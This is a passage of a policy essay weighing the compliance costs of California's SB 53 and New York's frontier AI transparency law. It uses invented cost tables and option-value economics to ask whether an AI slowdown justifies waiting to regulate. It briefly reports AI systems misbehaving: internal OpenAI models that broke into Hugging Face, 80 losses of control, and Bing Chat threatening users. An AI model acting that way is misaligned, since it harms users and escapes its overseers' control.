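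Neither the analysis nor the letters it reproduces from supporters and opponents give a figure for a developer's costs. Two better-known estimates do not supply one. Will Rinehart's estimate is for existing AI regulation in general and ranges widely, from $4 billion to $177 billion. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put compliance costs at roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, but it did not cover the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which were added later.

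Supporters have no good estimate of the cost, so they mostly argue from what companies were already doing. The bill's sponsors told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) similarly said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had policies like its own. If a company would have tested a model and published the results anyway, the law adds only the cost of making the documents comply.

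The law firm ZwillGen advised developers that complying with the law might require them to overhaul their existing policies, combine them into one framework and set up ways to monitor for incidents. Lawyers also have to read system cards, because a misleading sentence can now lead to a penalty as well as embarrassment. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The companies' voluntary disclosures also had gaps. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. These gaps complicate the supporters' argument, because the law adds more work and more benefit where it makes a company do something new, as it might have done with GPT-4.1, than where the company would have done the work anyway. Anthropic answered that a law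 would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures as their models became more powerful, which is a benefit even while the law requires little extra work.

Testing is usually the expensive part of a safety programme, especially laboratory trials with volunteers. Because SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks, a company that has promised such a trial must run it or revise the promise. Opponents overstate the law's cost when they count all testing, but supporters are also wrong to count none, because the law adds a cost for any company that would otherwise have cut back.

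### Which costs fall when progress slows

If AI progress slowed, some of a developer's costs would fall and others would continue. The invented figures below compare a busy year (six releases and five reportable incidents) with a quiet year (two releases and one incident).

| Duty | Price | Busy year | Quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the framework | $1 million a year | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
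| Incident and whistleblower channels | $500,000 a year | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | $250,000 a quarter | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Transparency reports | $750,000 per release | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Incident reports | $200,000 per incident | $1.0 million | $0.2 million |
| **Total** | | **$8.0 million** | **$4.2 million** |

Releases fall by two-thirds, but the total cost falls by a little under half because the first three duties cost $2.5 million in either year. New York's fee would be another fixed cost. If its office spent $2 million a year, as California's Department of Justice expected to, and five developers split that equally, each would pay $400,000 regardless of how many models it released.

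Slower progress could still bring many releases, because a company that could no longer make large improvements might release many small ones to keep its customers' attention. With ten releases and one incident, the total would be $10.2 million, more than in the busy year. SB 53 limits this cost by requiring a new report only for a new or substantially modified model, and each developer defines "substantially" in its own framework. Reports on small updates should also be shorter than the ones in this example.

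Incidents might not become rarer either, since their number depends on how carefully a company tests its models and how many people use them. The cost of reporting them depends even more on the legal definition. At $200,000 each, reports on the 80 losses of control at OpenAI would cost $16 million, twice the busy year's total. Short notices would cost much less, but supporters who want a wider definition can't assume reporting will stay as cheap as it is now.

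### Deadlines tied to a release

Both state laws require a transparency report by the day a model is released. Developers are often rushed at that point, because a rival may release something better the following week. If the report isn't ready, it can delay the release, or staff may rush it and do it badly. This pressure often falls on safety researchers, whose time might do more good elsewhere. If the laws had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to publish its results sooner or release the model later.

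A reporting deadline tied to release also draws attention away from models that companies use only internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were experimental and used only inside OpenAI. If publishing a report makes release troublesome enough, a company has a reason to keep a strong model to itself for longer.

Legislators could instead require reports on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, or within a month of release. SB 53 already requires reports on internal use every three months, though a developer may propose another reasonable schedule. Fixed deadlines let staff plan the work and let developers launch a model without waiting for a report. But customers may use a model for months before they can read about its risks, and a dangerous model can cause harm before the report is due.

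Requiring reports on a fixed schedule would also make slow years more expensive. If the developer in the example published four reports a year at $750,000 each, instead of one per release, its total cost would fall from $8 million to $6.5 million in the busy year but rise from $4.2 million to $5.7 million in the quiet one. Someone who expects slow progress therefore has a reason to prefer duties tied to releases, even though these cause more rushed work when progress is fast. Legislators could reduce the trade-off by letting a developer send a one-page update when nothing important has changed.

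### Secrets and compelled speech

Some critics think the documentation requirements are more burdensome than they seem. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that publishing detailed reports would expose business secrets and show attackers the weak points in a model's protections. It also complained of an "impractical level of detailed planning" for speculative dangers. It was objecting to an earlier draft, but the final law still requires frameworks and reports.

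The law addresses the worry about secrets mainly by letting developers redact whatever they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The Chamber replied that even such a description could reveal something. This seems a small risk for most documents, since a rival would learn very little from "we removed the results of a weapons test". Deciding what to remove still takes lawyers' and engineers' time, and heavy redaction makes the report less useful to readers.

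American companies can also argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Courts usually give governments more freedom to make companies disclose plain facts about a product. The date of an incident or the result of a test is close to a plain fact, but an explanation of which risks a company considers catastrophic is closer to an opinion. The parts of frontier laws that require such explanations are therefore more open to challenge, and a state would have to pay to defend them even if it won.

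### Several states and smaller firms

A developer that operates across the United States may have to satisfy several governments. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In a comment thread at Hyperdimensional, a commenter who appears to be Dean Ball argues that conflicting state mandates would be a mistake, and that transparency done badly can become "extremely burdensome or even a form of prescriptive regulation". The commenter gives the example of climate laws under which companies report how much fossil fuel they have replaced with solar power, which in effect requires them to replace some.

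California's and New York's rules conflict little at present. One framework and one transparency report can satisfy both, and a company that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The added work is mostly a second set of filings. Both states also let their officials accept a federal incident report in place of a state one, if federal rules are at least as strict.

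A single federal law could remove the duplication, but it might also weaken state powers. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft that combined public safety frameworks with a three-year block on state laws regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, as saying the bill would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". The draft also set penalties of up to $1 million a day, so one national rule could still be harsher than several state ones.

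The effect on smaller firms is a stronger reason for concern about fixed costs. The $8 million in the example would be 1.6 per cent of revenue for a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue. It would be about 0.01 per cent for Anthropic, which was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a report that Kahn cites. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that only it can easily follow. Amodei replied that the company tries to design proposals to slow the leading developers and help their smaller competitors, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget.

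SB 53's revenue test follows that approach, with a cutoff well above the roughly $100 million that Anthropic had suggested as one possibility. Its civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to publish its basic report does not face the $1 million fine. Exemptions answer most of the objection for start-ups, but a company just above the cutoff still takes on all the fixed duties at once. A legislature could phase those duties in over a year or two.

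### Tightening and queues for approval

Opponents may accept that today's duties cost little and still fear what will follow. They can point to OpenAI's request that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards", quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). Ziosi says that SB 53 should not be the last step, and that California needs more information on serious incidents and better ways to assess models. New York's office may add reporting duties by regulation, without a new legislative vote.

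For someone who supports only low-cost reporting, it therefore matters who can change the law and how. In California, widening the definition of an incident requires another bill, which opponents can fight on its merits. New York's office can ask for more information, but the law does not authorise it to require approval before release. The possibility of later tightening is a fair reason to limit a regulator's powers in the statute, but a weaker reason to reject the first version, especially when the pressure to tighten comes from an incident that the first version did not cover.

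Sacks's August 2026 warning was about a different kind of rule. He said that a regulatory agency for AI would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and put the United States behind China. Suppose an agency can review four models a month and developers submit five. After a year, 12 models are waiting, and the next one must wait three months. At the recent pace of progress, that delay would seriously set back a company at the frontier.

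A licensing rule could create such a queue, but the state transparency laws can't, because a developer may release its model as soon as it has published the report, even if officials in Sacramento take six months to read it. Peter Wildeford draws the same distinction in Transformer, describing disclosure as a request for information rather than an instruction about what to do. Kahn's reply to Sacks, that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, may help the case for licensing, but a defender of transparency rules doesn't need it.

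## Whether slow progress is a reason to wait

Supporters of transparency laws treat the cost of complying as insurance against harm from AI. Whether that insurance is worthwhile depends on its cost and on how likely the harm is, and a slowdown in AI progress changes both.

### The sum behind the insurance argument

A rule is worth having for a given year if

p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance that the danger arrives in that year, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the rule would prevent, and c is the rule's cost for that year. The left-hand side is the rule's expected benefit.

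Suppose L is $100 billion and r is 2 per cent. The rule would then save $2 billion if the danger arrived. These figures, like those in the table, are invented.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the danger in a year (p) | 5% | 1% |
| Expected benefit (p × r × L) | $100 million | $20 million |
| Cost (c) | $50 million | $20 million |
| Benefit divided by cost | 2 | 1 |

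The slowdown cuts the rule's cost by 60 per cent but the probability of the danger by 80 per cent, so the rule becomes worse value. The cost would have had to fall to $10 million to keep the ratio at 2. A slowdown makes a rule better value only if the rule's cost falls by a larger percentage than the probability of the danger. In the earlier example of one developer's busy and quiet years, the cost of complying fell by a little under half. The rule would therefore have become better value if the probability had fallen from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, but not if it had fallen to 2 per cent.

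The slogan "cheaper insurance" is therefore right about the rule's cost but often wrong about its value. A lower cost reduces the probability at which the rule breaks even, c ÷ (r × L), from 2.5 per cent to 1 per cent in the table. Someone who still puts the danger at 2 per cent a year after a disappointing model should oppose the rule at $50 million and support it at $20 million. But most people who come to believe in a slowdown also lower their estimate of the danger. If that estimate falls in the same proportion as the cost, the rule is no better value than before.

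Defenders of transparency rules can still make the more modest claim that a rule may remain worth its cost after a slowdown. A slowdown can't remove the dangers of models that already exist, and after Mythos it is hard to argue that those models contribute nothing to p. If they accounted for two of the original five percentage points, p could not fall below 2 per cent, so the expected benefit would be at least $40 million and the ratio would be back at 2.

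Opponents can adjust the calculation too. If they think there is a 1 per cent chance that this year's cheap rule will lead to a needless one costing $5 billion, they should add $50 million to c, raising it from $20 million to $70 million. The value of r is also close to a guess, since nobody has measured how much harm disclosure prevents. If r were actually 0.2 per cent, the rule would cost more than its expected benefit in both columns.

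### What waiting is worth

A better argument for sceptics than a low p is that, if dangerous models are ten years away, legislators could spend some of those years finding out which dangers are real and then write a better law. On this view, even a rule that passes the test above may be worth postponing, because the test compares acting now with never acting and leaves out acting later.

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a decision open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea for the environment in 1974, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed it for business investment. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out both versions and shows that they are formally the same.

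In the environmental version, a government decides whether to develop a piece of land now or leave it alone and decide again later. Development is permanent. Suppose that in the later period developed land will be worth 10, while wild land will be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances. A planner who uses averages compares 10 with 9 and sees no reason to hold back. But a planner who waits will know the true value before choosing, and will get 10 half the time and 18 the other half, an average of 14. Waiting is worth 4 more than the averages suggest, so the planner should develop now only if doing so brings in more than 4 in the meantime. In Fisher's notation, with θ for the unknown and B₂ for the later benefit, the option value is

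E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

where 0 stands for wild land, 1 for developed land and E for an average over the possible values of θ. It is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts can do at least as well on average as someone who chooses before.

Dixit and Pindyck give the example of a firm deciding whether to build a factory. Suppose the factory costs $10 million and would earn $1 million this year, then either $1.5 million or $0.5 million every year after, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected earnings are worth $11 million, so building now yields an expected profit of $1 million. If the firm waits a year to see which level earnings reach, it can choose to build only if they are high. Waiting is worth about $2.95 million today, nearly three times as much, even though the firm gives up the first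 year's income.

Fisher adds that the option to postpone has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting, a condition that matters a great deal for AI. A firm that would know no more next year than it does now gains nothing from the delay.

### Which mistake is harder to undo

The two examples support opposite conclusions about regulation. Option value favours restraining the developer in the first, where the damaging step is permanent, and holding on to the money in the second, where the spending is permanent. A rule for frontier models could involve both, since money spent on compliance cannot be recovered and a catastrophe might be irreversible.

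Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models both kinds of permanence together. A policy to stop a pollutant costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. Each ton of accumulated pollution now does $20 of harm a year, and in ten years this will be either $10 or $30, with equal chances. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should adopt the policy immediately, for a net gain of $500 million. But it does better by $87 million if it waits the ten years and acts only if the harm is high, because there is an even chance that it will never have to spend the $2 billion. If the damage lasts longer, with the pollutant dispersing at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, acting at once is better by $162 million.

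Another of his results supports the sceptics' case. If the harm is either nothing or $40, with the same average as before, the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million. The chance that the government will regret having spent the money is still one-half, but the regret would be greater, so it gains more by finding out first. Someone who thinks that AI catastrophes may be entirely imaginary can fairly cite this result against an expensive rule.

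But the result depends on damage building up steadily and on a government that can act as soon as it knows. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, discusses damage that is barely noticeable until it passes an unknown threshold and then becomes severe. That possibility favours earlier and stronger action, although he does not claim to have a formula for how much earlier. The catastrophes that frontier laws address are more like this threshold kind, because a model that almost enables an amateur to make a weapon does almost no harm.

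Even for climate policy, which they have studied for decades, economists disagree about whether lasting damage usually outweighs the benefit of waiting. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that it typically does in realistic climate models. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, writes that the economic effect, which favors waiting, is often larger. He counts political inflexibility as part of that effect, because a policy that can't be repealed is a permanent commitment, like building a factory.

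For AI, the answer depends on the type of rule. A developer's disclosure spending is mostly salaries, which stop if the legislature repeals the law, whereas the theft of model weights can't be undone. Waiting therefore saves little on a transparency rule. It could save a great deal on a licensing agency, or on security that takes years to install and slows everyone's research. If progress is slow, irreversible harm is also less likely during the wait, which strengthens the case for postponing the expensive rules. But Winter and Bullock, who want governments to prepare for powerful AI, concede that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to repeal than people expect.

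### Evidence that arrives only if someone asks for it

The argument for waiting depends on the evidence arriving. The 1 per cent in the slow-progress column could be an average of two possibilities that officials consider equally likely, a 2 per cent chance of the danger each year and no chance at all. The rule would gain a net $20 million a year in the first case and lose $20 million a year in the second.

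If officials learned after one year which case was true, they could apply the rule only if it was needed. Over the next nine years, this would be worth an average of $90 million, half of nine times $20 million. They could go without the rule for the first year and still gain the $90 million if the evidence would emerge anyway, but waiting would gain them nothing if it would emerge only because developers had to report what they found. The disagreement about timing then depends entirely on where the evidence comes from. No real set of reports would settle the matter in a year, so $90 million is the most that information could be worth in this example.

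Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing. Some side effects of a technology become visible only with time, while others appear only when people build or use more of it. They prove that, in their model, the safest policy for a regulator who doesn't know what a company knows or wants is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The cap doesn't constrain a company that was going more slowly anyway. A slowdown in AI would provide some of the same benefit without a law, because people would have longer to study each generation of models before the next, though they would still need access to the facts.

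*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how firms adopt AI, considers a firm that can install a system fully, run a small pilot, or wait. If the firm waits, it keeps its options open but learns nothing about its own organisation. A pilot costs something and is worthwhile only if it changes what the firm can do later. A transparency law also costs something, and it is worthwhile only if it changes what officials can do later. If no official has the time or skill to read the reports, the developers' spending will produce very little learning.

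This issue is also central to a dispute over "evidence-based AI policy". When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing law until they understood AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, wrote that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy".

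*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from appearing. Its example is Bing Chat, which Microsoft released in February 2023 and which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published what had caused them. Companies also have legal reasons not to write dangers down. The paper quotes a business guide warning that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help a plaintiff in court.

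Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems (as a ban on a food ingredient does), from process rules, which limit how they go about it (as a duty to print nutrition facts does). The researchers accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to hurry with process rules. They list 15 process rules that would produce evidence, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and commissioning independent risk assessments.

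This distinction answers most of the case for waiting to require disclosure. Their historical argument is weaker. They show that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more evidence to delay regulation, and that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that the original article did not disclose. Both facts are reasons to read such calls carefully, but people with an interest in delay can still be right that the evidence is limited. The two sides also partly agree. Bommasani's group called for incident reporting and monitoring, though without giving regulators a definite role, and its warning applied to highly committal policy, which does not include a duty to publish documents.

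### The time it takes to build institutions

A government that waits for good evidence may be unable to use it. If it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers, a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will start too late. Winter and Bullock include this risk among the four assumptions behind the strategy they call radical optionality. The others are that transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) is a real possibility within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.

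They would avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well. They propose transparency and reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, better security for model weights and much more hiring. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. By their account, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

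The argument from lead times is stronger for some of these measures than for others. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, so a legislature that has already agreed on a disclosure law can put it into effect fairly quickly. Reaching agreement took longer, since Newsom had vetoed the earlier bill a year before. Testing laboratories and experienced staff take the longest to build up, and they are useful only if somebody pays for them while progress is slow. Winter and Bullock report that governments on both sides of the Atlantic are struggling to hire qualified people because AI companies pay so much more. They put the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at roughly ten times that of its American counterpart, and consider even that far too small.

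They acknowledge that the measures "would mostly be redundant" if progress reached a plateau and it became clear that transformative systems were not on the horizon. Both conditions must hold. In August 2025 there was a disappointing product but no plateau, so even someone who accepted this concession had no reason to drop the measures. The strategy still relies on forecasting, because it depends on the first assumption. Someone who puts the chance of transformative AI within ten years near zero has little reason to adopt it.

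Winter and Bullock also take the insurance argument too far. They say governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, because even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, the remaining 5 per cent justifies it a thousand times over. In the formula, this amounts to making L so large that p, r and c hardly matter. The same reasoning would justify almost any precaution, including the licensing regimes they oppose. They avoid that result by counting harm to innovation separately and refusing to accept much of it. But spending money has a real cost too, since a government could use that money to prevent pandemics.

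### Delay is not cancellation

A slowdown may only move the danger to a later date. In the first table, a 5 per cent chance every year adds up to about 40 per cent over ten years, and a 1 per cent chance every year adds up to about the same over 50 years. Someone who moved from the first column to the second would have no less reason to expect the danger eventually.

This does not by itself justify paying for a rule now. Ten years of the rule at $50 million a year cost $500 million, while 50 years at $20 million a year cost $1 billion, so people in the slow-progress world pay twice as much for protection against the same total danger. If they could see the danger coming, they would do better to go without the rule for the first few decades.

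Legislators probably can't predict very well when AGI will arrive. According to *Broad Timelines*, by the research organisation Forethought, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five years within a five-year period. A government that had planned around the earlier forecast would have expected to have decades to prepare, then found that it had little time left. Forethought concludes that most people should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Across such a range, a slowdown makes the early dates less likely but doesn't rule them out. A rule that imposes little burden and can stay in place across the whole range therefore has an advantage over one that legislators must introduce at the right moment.

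### Actions that people would not regret

In *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) sorts policies by whether people would regret them if powerful AI arrived late. He calls several of them "no regret" actions because they would be useful whether it arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. These include outside organisations that test AI, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at AI companies.

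He then names three actions that people might regret. Extreme security would make life at the companies miserable and slow their research. Requiring outside testing before each release would be very expensive and might provoke a backlash, and he sees the fight over SB 1047 as a preview of it. If a campaign dramatised one particular misuse that never happened, the public would be harder to warn afterwards. Security is on both lists, so whether people would regret a measure depends partly on how far they take it.

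Transparency laws are on neither of Clark's lists, but they resemble the first group more than the second as long as they stay at about the level of California's. The name "no regret" is slightly generous, because Clark's test covers different arrival dates for powerful AI but not the possibility that it never arrives, in which case some of the money would be wasted. He also thinks the no-regret measures would almost certainly be insufficient if powerful systems arrived by the end of 2026 or in 2027, so a government that adopts only those measures accepts some risk of doing too little.

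Two prominent sceptics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also support disclosure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They say transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, research funding and more technical expertise in government would help however AI develops.

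Narayanan and Kapoor reach this position without the formula at the start of this section, which they would reject. Insurers can price car accidents because there are millions of past accidents to count, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions prove false, and that people with different values can accept. Their criticism is a good reason to distrust any precise value of p. One still has to judge whether a rule's benefits are worth its cost, and the break-even figure helps somewhat. It is easier to judge whether the danger is clearly above 1 per cent a year than to estimate it, although experts disagree so widely that some people will honestly answer yes and others no.

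Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They oppose requiring licences to build or distribute models and banning the release of model weights. They argue that such rules restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people do not share. They also argue that the rules would become harder to enforce as training got cheaper, and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose failures would affect everybody. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to limit and recover from harm wherever it starts. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA makes biological attacks harder whether or not the attackers use AI.

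They kept to this view after Mythos. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their economic argument but thinks AI's dangers justify restricting what companies can release. They argue that adversaries can match the leading models within months, so restrictions provide only a little time, which governments should use to help hospitals, schools and power grids defend themselves. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention, and list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who fear AI more than they do.

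Slow effects on jobs and growth are poor evidence that misuse will be slow to arrive. A company needs years to reorganise its work around a new model, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker does not have to go through that process.

These writers disagree, however, about compulsory outside assessment. Casper and colleagues include it among their process rules, and Winter and Bullock want audits once disclosure is working well. Clark thought in March 2025 that compulsory testing before release would be extremely costly. Auditing documents is much cheaper than running new laboratory trials, so the disagreement may partly be about what outside assessors would have to do. Someone who expects slow progress has a stronger reason to accept duties to disclose than duties to test.

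### Expiry dates

Legislators could offer sceptics a transparency law that expires after, say, five years unless they vote to renew it. If repeal is difficult, an end date restores some of the flexibility that option value requires. Supporters would have to defend the law again once five years of reports were available, and if the sceptics turned out to be right, it would not stay in force indefinitely.

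The compromise has a serious flaw if progress is slow, because the law could easily lapse just because the danger had not arrived yet. If the annual chance of its arriving is 1 per cent, there is a 95 per cent probability that it will not arrive within the five years, and legislators will then be tempted to conclude that the law was unnecessary. But five years without it are also likely, at 77 per cent, if the annual chance is 5 per cent. Someone who had thought the two rates equally probable should then be only 55 per cent confident in the lower one.

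Renewal may also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills passed by Congress in 2023 became law, so an expiry date in a federal statute could amount to a delayed repeal. Companies would anticipate this, and Pindyck observes that firms put off some of the investments a policy is meant to bring about when the policy may be reversed. A developer that expected a reporting law to expire might assign a few contractors to it and never build a proper system for detecting incidents. The law would then cost less but produce less information, which weakens the case for renewing it.

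An end date works better when a mistaken rule does great damage while it lasts. For example, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which could take a model off the market, are limited to 90 days. The same reasoning applies to laws that block other laws, because a short block is easier to correct than a long one. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, and the later draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed only three years. Winter and Bullock object to blocking state rules before there are federal ones to replace them, because Congress would find it hard to reverse the decision.

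Legislators could make the end date of a disclosure law conditional. The law would continue by default and lapse only if an independent body found that the best models had stopped improving on several agreed measures for some years, and that existing models posed no serious danger. The law could then end if the sceptics' forecast came true, but a quiet period or a deadlocked legislature would not be enough to end it. A narrower version would suspend only the detailed frameworks and reports, and leave incident reporting and whistleblower protection in force. Those two duties impose little burden in a year when nothing goes wrong, and officials would learn through them that the slowdown was over.
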